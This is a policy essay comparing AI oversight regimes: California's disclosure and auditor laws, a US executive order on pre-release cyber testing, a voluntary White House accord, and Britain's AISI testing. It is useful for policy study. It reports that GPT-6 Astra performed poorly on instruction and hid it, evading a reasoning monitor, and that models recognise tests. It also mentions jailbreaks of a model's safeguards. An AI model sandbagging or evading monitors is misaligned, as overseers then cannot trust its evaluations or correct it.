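The legal document also covers smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the company adopts California's thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It says it will not deploy a model without more safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it gives no number for an acceptable level.

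Publishing the tiers still lets outsiders check the company's reasoning. At the second tier for loss of control, a model can reliably evade a variety of detection methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, such a monitor rarely noticed when GPT-6 Astra followed an instruction to perform poorly and hide it. One test may not be enough to place Astra in that tier. But a reader who has both the tiers and the test results can ask OpenAI why Astra does or doesn't belong there, although SB 53 gives the reader no right to an answer.

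### Is disclosure enough?

AEI argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The record partly supports this. Neither state had to wait for technical standards, which delayed the EU's high-risk rules, and neither law names a particular test that could become obsolete. However, the compute threshold will become outdated, as the EU's has. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can adopt them, whereas the European Commission can change its threshold itself.

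Disclosure has been less successful at producing evidence. The public gets frameworks and system cards, which the leading companies mostly published anyway. The state also receives confidential summaries of internal risks, which are new and potentially valuable. But the law did not capture the best-known incident of its first year, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from OpenAI's voluntary account.

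Neither law requires anyone outside the company to find a model safe before release. Publishing a risk gives customers, investors and journalists a chance to react, but they may react too slowly, and the people most at risk may not be customers. A few months of reports could prompt a good response to a danger that develops gradually, such as a rise in fraud, but an engineered pandemic would not leave that much time. Disclosure is therefore a reasonable rule for most AI risks but a weak one for the few that are both severe and irreversible.

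### Mandatory audits

Supporters of mandatory audits also want someone outside the company to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Under the fullest version of the proposal, a government would set a safety standard, the developer would submit a safety case, and an independent auditor would examine it before release. A regulator could block a model that failed. The rules would initially cover only the ten or twelve companies that spend at least $10 billion a year on AI research and development, so startups would avoid the cost.

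Companies might capture the auditors, who are few and often depend on the same developers for work. Supporters would compare each auditor's findings with those of rival auditors, government institutes and people paid bounties for finding flaws. The auditor's methods also matter. Suppose 4 in 100 planned releases have a severe flaw and the developers' own tests catch two of them. An auditor who reruns those tests would miss the other two, while one who uses different methods and catches half of what remains would miss only one.

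Another reply is that nobody yet knows how to write the standard, since models can recognise when they are being tested and there is no good way to measure some dangers. Supporters answer that aviation and medicine also began without mature safety science, and that legal pressure helped create it. This is partly true, but drug regulators could count the patients who recovered or died.

It would be sensible to separate audits of whether a company kept its commitments from audits of whether its models are safe. States could soon require auditors to check that a company followed its framework, ran the tests it described and reported all the results, since this is already feasible. Judging whether a model is safe is much harder, so a power to block releases should start with the few dangers for which assessors have useful tests, such as cyberattacks.

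California has begun to build a profession of AI auditors without requiring companies to hire them. Moses explains that SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, creates state certification for these auditors. A company that hires a certified auditor can cite the audit if someone later sues it, though the audit doesn't settle the case. The state has until May 2027 to set the certification criteria. A second law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards from 2029.

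After that summer's incidents, Newsom also revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents defeating companies' security protocols and individuals apparently trying to make bioweapons with AI. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) describes proposals under study, including placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies and requiring an emergency shutoff. State agencies' recommendations were due on 16 November.

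Some people who worry about AI think audits before release come at the wrong stage. Replying to Moses, a commenter called Raemon argued that the next few models won't be unsafe to release, and that the urgent task is to slow training. He expects safety requirements to be "more like a speedbump than a real delay". He may be wrong about the next few models, but the July break-in supports his concern with earlier stages, because an audit before release would not have covered a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

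Californian legislators introduced bills on 7 December that go further. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53. The more drastic SB 27 would limit the computing power that companies use for AI research and delay the use of new models in that research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports both bills. Californian laws usually take effect the January after they pass, so these would start in 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators voted to bring them in sooner. At the recent pace, AI time horizons would grow about twelvefold by 2028.

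## The United States and Britain: voluntary government testing

The American and British governments both test frontier models before release, but only when the developer agrees. President Trump gave the American arrangement its current form on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. Britain has relied on agreements with developers since 2023.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had submitted models for testing to a centre in the Commerce Department before the order. The order gives national security agencies the lead and concentrates on the danger of hacking.

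The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. They also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models qualify.

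In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The partners are meant to use their early access to protect critical infrastructure. This is close to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, except that the government tests the model first and helps choose the partners.

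The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. That is a sensible response to Glasswing, whose partners found flaws faster than anyone could repair them. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order provides no new money, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse.

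Under a final clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The clause limits only that section, so the government keeps its powers under other laws, including the export controls that it applied to Anthropic the same month. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model. A developer can therefore decline the tests, but the government may still restrict the model's release.

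In August, five Democratic senators called the Trump administration's oversight of new models unpredictable and its standards for judging a model's risk opaque (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

### What 30 days can test

An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. The White House planned to sign it on 21 May but postponed the ceremony because of concerns about American competitiveness, according to Taft. The version that Trump signed 12 days later gave the government 30 days.

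The concern was reasonable, because a developer that waited three months could fall well behind a rival that didn't. At the recent pace, the length of the tasks that the best models can complete grows by about a fifth in 30 days and by about three-quarters in 90.

But testers also find fewer flaws in the shorter window. Suppose, as in the example for the 2023 proposal, that every two months of testing halves the chance that a severe flaw stays hidden. Testers would then find about 29% of such flaws in 30 days and about 65% in 90 days. If 2% of models have a severe flaw and delay costs $400 million a month, the extra 60 days are worth their cost only when the flaw would do more than about $113 billion of damage that nobody could prevent after release. A few cyberattacks might do that much damage, but most would not.

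Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could give officials a single day and still comply with the order. The period ends when the model goes to trusted partners, not to the public, so its usefulness depends on how slowly the developer stages the release. If the framework had existed in time for Mythos Preview, a full window would have opened on 8 March. The public first got a model of that class on 9 June, three months later. For GPT-6 Astra, a full window would have opened on 4 August, and paying customers were due to get the model within days of its first release on 3 September.

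A month is long enough to discover that a model is dangerously good at hacking. The experts who tested Astra for OpenAI needed between 12 and 29 hours for each successful attack on a browser or operating system. Even if every attack took 29 hours, government testers could fit about 25 into 30 days one after another, and many more in parallel. Government testers may also know about real attacks and defences that companies don't.

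It is much harder to show in a month that a model's safeguards will hold. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 before its release, yet researchers got around its safeguards within weeks. The 30 days also have to include repairs. If testers report a serious flaw on day 25, only five days remain to fix it and test the fix.

The FDA also gets 30 days to review a company's plan for a first human trial, which is a fair amount of time for deciding whether a small, supervised group may use something new. But the FDA can stop the trial, and it spends months reviewing the drug again before general sale. The order gives officials no power to stop a release and provides for no second review. The order also does not cover biological weapons or loss of control.

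### A secret standard

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to an official, the White House completed the framework by its August deadline. The White House did not publish the framework.

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. Attackers could learn from a realistic hacking test, and a model can score well on published questions because the answers were in its training data, as probably happened with some of Astra's questions. But secrecy also means few people can notice a mistake in the tests.

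The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the Director of the NSA helps set the standard and then decides whether a model meets it. If the benchmarks omitted attacks on industrial control systems and a model was very good at them, the Director would conclude that the model wasn't covered, and no outside expert would be able to object.

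The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations. These centres have secure buildings and the right staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for income. Government agencies would make the final decision. The centres would be less independent of the government, since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of them. But they would still provide a second set of experts, which the current process lacks.

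The NSA has a further conflict of interest because it both defends American computer systems and breaks into foreign ones. A model that finds unknown flaws is useful for both, and the agency may sometimes prefer exploiting a flaw to having it fixed. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but the public can't check what they are. The Congressional Research Service adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

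The choice of trusted partners should be less secretive. The Federation wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish selection criteria based on what an organisation does. A water company that was denied early access could then at least find out why.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, after the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, are not among them.

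The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems |
| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
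| Independent board committee | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company acts on them |

On 20 September, an OpenAI training run continued for hours after monitoring had caught a problem. The accord's layers of oversight could help in such cases. Under the accord, the checking team should have run drills and found that alerts didn't stop runs quickly. The auditor should have asked whether the drills were realistic, and the board committee should have made sure someone fixed the problem before the next run.

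The accord is broader than Executive Order 14409 because it covers training and includes biological and chemical risks. But it sets no limit on the risk a company may take, so an auditor could truthfully report that all of a company's controls work as intended even if they are far too weak.

The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord does allow that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. The people involved already disagree about how much they have achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord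 "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with accepting responsibility for safety.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the government's AI task force agreed some with the companies in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the commitments remain voluntary.

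This order is odd, because companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. Auditors who arrive early could improve the drafts, but any who help write the controls will later be checking their own work.

Desai (2026) raises this worry, among others, in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*. The accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably gain business from strict rules about qualifications, but the gap is real. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor to confirm that it has a monitoring system, or by letting the auditor secretly plant bad behaviour in live training runs and count how much of it staff catch and stop. Only the second audit would be likely to expose a failure like the one on 20 September.

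Congress responded to a similar problem in financial auditing in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. It barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect the auditors. The United States has no equivalent national rules or board for AI auditors, and California's independence rules for them start only in 2029. Until then, the AI companies could answer much of the criticism by publishing the auditor's name, its other business with the company, what it examined and what it was not allowed to see.

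### The bill that one senator blocked

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a compulsory alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. Belmore (2026) reports this in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, citing Warner's office. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) confirms it with quotations from both senators' floor speeches.

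The Senate did not vote on the bill, which was so new that it had no number. Warner had asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects, so its failure gives almost no indication of how a majority would have voted.

The bill would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to write enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release, whereas the order set a maximum of 30. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Warner had been working towards this since July, when he introduced a separate bill for compulsory government testing (Curi, 2026, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*). That month he compared such tests to the safety standards for drugs and cars (Senator Mark Warner's office,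 2026).

Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal rules to deal with the growing number of state laws, and warned Congress against legislating hastily. His point about authority is good, and it applies at least as well to the NSA's role under the executive order. Letting developers appeal could address it. His point about haste is also fair, since unanimous consent would have skipped most of the usual debate.

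Cruz said he was still working on his own bill on catastrophic risk with the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported the same day that bipartisan talks had stalled. Compulsory tests had support from Democrats and at least one Republican, Josh Hawley, who called for them in a newspaper article that day. The Senate then left Washington, and Warner expected it to stay away until after the 3 November elections.

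### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers help certify their own aircraft. It authorises some of a company's employees to check designs on its behalf, because the company has far more engineers and knows the aircraft better. The results are usually excellent. The best-known exception is the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017.

Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. The FAA delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing, including that of MCAS. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and let it move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. A single faulty sensor could trigger it, and it could activate again after a pilot had corrected it.

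Key FAA officials missed the change because they were relying on a description of the weaker version. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds, but most pilots had never heard of MCAS because Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave it out of their manual. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

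Regulators grounded the aircraft after the second crash, and the FAA kept it out of service in the United States for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress changed the law. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and changes to them. The FAA can still delegate work, but it must approve the employees who act on its behalf, and it must review assumptions about pilot behavior before delegating work on critical features.

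Like Boeing, AI developers know more about their products than the government does, and they also change them late. If the NSA tests a model in the first week of a 30-day window and the developer continues training it, the released version may have abilities that nobody in government has seen. Any testing agreement should require the developer to report any changes it makes after the test. The FAA could ground an aircraft after the assessment it had delegated failed, but the White House accord gives nobody an equivalent power.

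### Britain's agreements with developers

Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. At a summit at Bletchley Park that November, leading developers agreed that governments should test their models before and after release. Progress was slow at first, and Politico reported the following April that several of the companies had still not given the institute access to their models before release.

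By 2026 AISI was testing many of the most important models, including Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Astra, and it came closer than other testers to a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. But AISI tests models by agreement with their developers, who can limit how long it has and which version it tests. In its October paper, AISI still preferred developing good practice with companies to imposing requirements on them.

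Its access may also depend on the United States. City AM reported in September 2026 that the Americans had asked to test new models first. If they used a full 30 days and the developer wouldn't wait longer, British testers would start work when the first partners already had the model.

The governing Labour Party promised in 2024 to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models, but it had introduced no such law by December 2026, when the argument revived. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) describes a speech on 5 December in which Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, including models whose weights anyone can download. She compared this with safety assessment in aviation and drug development.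 She also contrasted AISI's budget of £80 million a year with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion, 25,000 times as much. AISI doesn't need to match that spending, most of which pays for things like chips and buildings, but its budget has to cover every developer's models.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing the next day. He argued that British law can do little to restrain a technology developed mainly in the United States and China. If Britain acted alone, companies might withhold their models, and the country would lack the tools it needs to defend itself. The government prefers an international agreement and plans to propose a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections before those negotiations end.

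Reynolds's fear has some basis. Apple and Meta both held back AI products from the EU in 2024, citing its rules. But his argument is strongest against laws meant to slow development, and a duty to allow testing is much milder. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already let AISI test their models voluntarily, and they sell in the EU, where the rules demand more. A law requiring this access would change little for them and would mainly affect companies that refuse it.

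Suppose a developer earns £1 billion a year in Britain, and a compulsory test would delay its release there by a month. The delay would cost it at most about £83 million in sales, far less than it would lose by leaving the market. If AISI tested the model during the same 30 days as the Americans, there might be no delay at all. A small developer with few British customers might well stay away, so the law should apply only to the largest developers.

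### Voluntary or compulsory?

The three arrangements compare as follows:

| | Executive Order 14409 | White House accord | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The NSA and other agencies | The company and an auditor it hires | AISI |
| When | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | During training and deployment | Whenever the developer agrees, often before release |
| What is acceptable | No public standard; a secret threshold decides which models count | Whatever the company's own standards allow | No legal standard |
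| How long it took | 60 days from order to framework | About three months from signing to the first deadlines | No compulsory testing after three years |

Speed is the best argument for voluntary schemes. The American framework was ready in two months, while the EU took 64 months to go from a proposal to enforceable rules for general-purpose models. Officials can also revise a secret benchmark as soon as it becomes too easy for models, without asking Congress.

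Voluntary schemes can also give governments better access. A developer that expects help may reveal a problem early, while one that expects a fine may show its regulator only what the law demands and will probably involve its lawyers. Voluntary schemes work particularly well when both sides want the same result. For example, an AI company doesn't want criminals to use its model to attack a power station, and the NSA may know of a weakness that the company might not find on its own.

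The other benefit is expertise. Nobody yet knows how to write a good general standard for frontier models, but officials who test them regularly will learn what a future law should require.

The biggest problem with voluntary testing is that the least careful companies can stay out. Suppose eight developers join a scheme, each with a 1% chance of releasing a severely flawed model, and two refuse, each with a 5% chance. The two that refuse would account for more than half of the expected flawed models. The Congressional Research Service lists non-participation among the order's possible gaps, along with narrow criteria for covered models and too short a review.

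Companies that join can also leave when testing becomes inconvenient, which is likely to happen when a model is unusually powerful and a rival is close behind. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted on the Senate floor that companies preparing to go public would put safety before their share price. Anthropic's weakened promise to pause gives his doubt some support.

Even when everyone takes part, nobody in government has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the NSA found that a model could disable a hospital's computers, the developer could still release it. The government might then impose export controls, as it did with Anthropic in June. Those controls may stop a dangerous release, but a developer can't know in advance what would trigger them.

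A short law that made only the access compulsory would keep most of the advantages of voluntary testing. It would require the largest developers to give a named public body access to each new model for a set minimum period, report any changes made after the tests, and reply in writing to serious findings before release. Officials could still keep the tests secret and revise them at will. Congress or Parliament could pass such a law before deciding who, if anyone, should be able to block a release.
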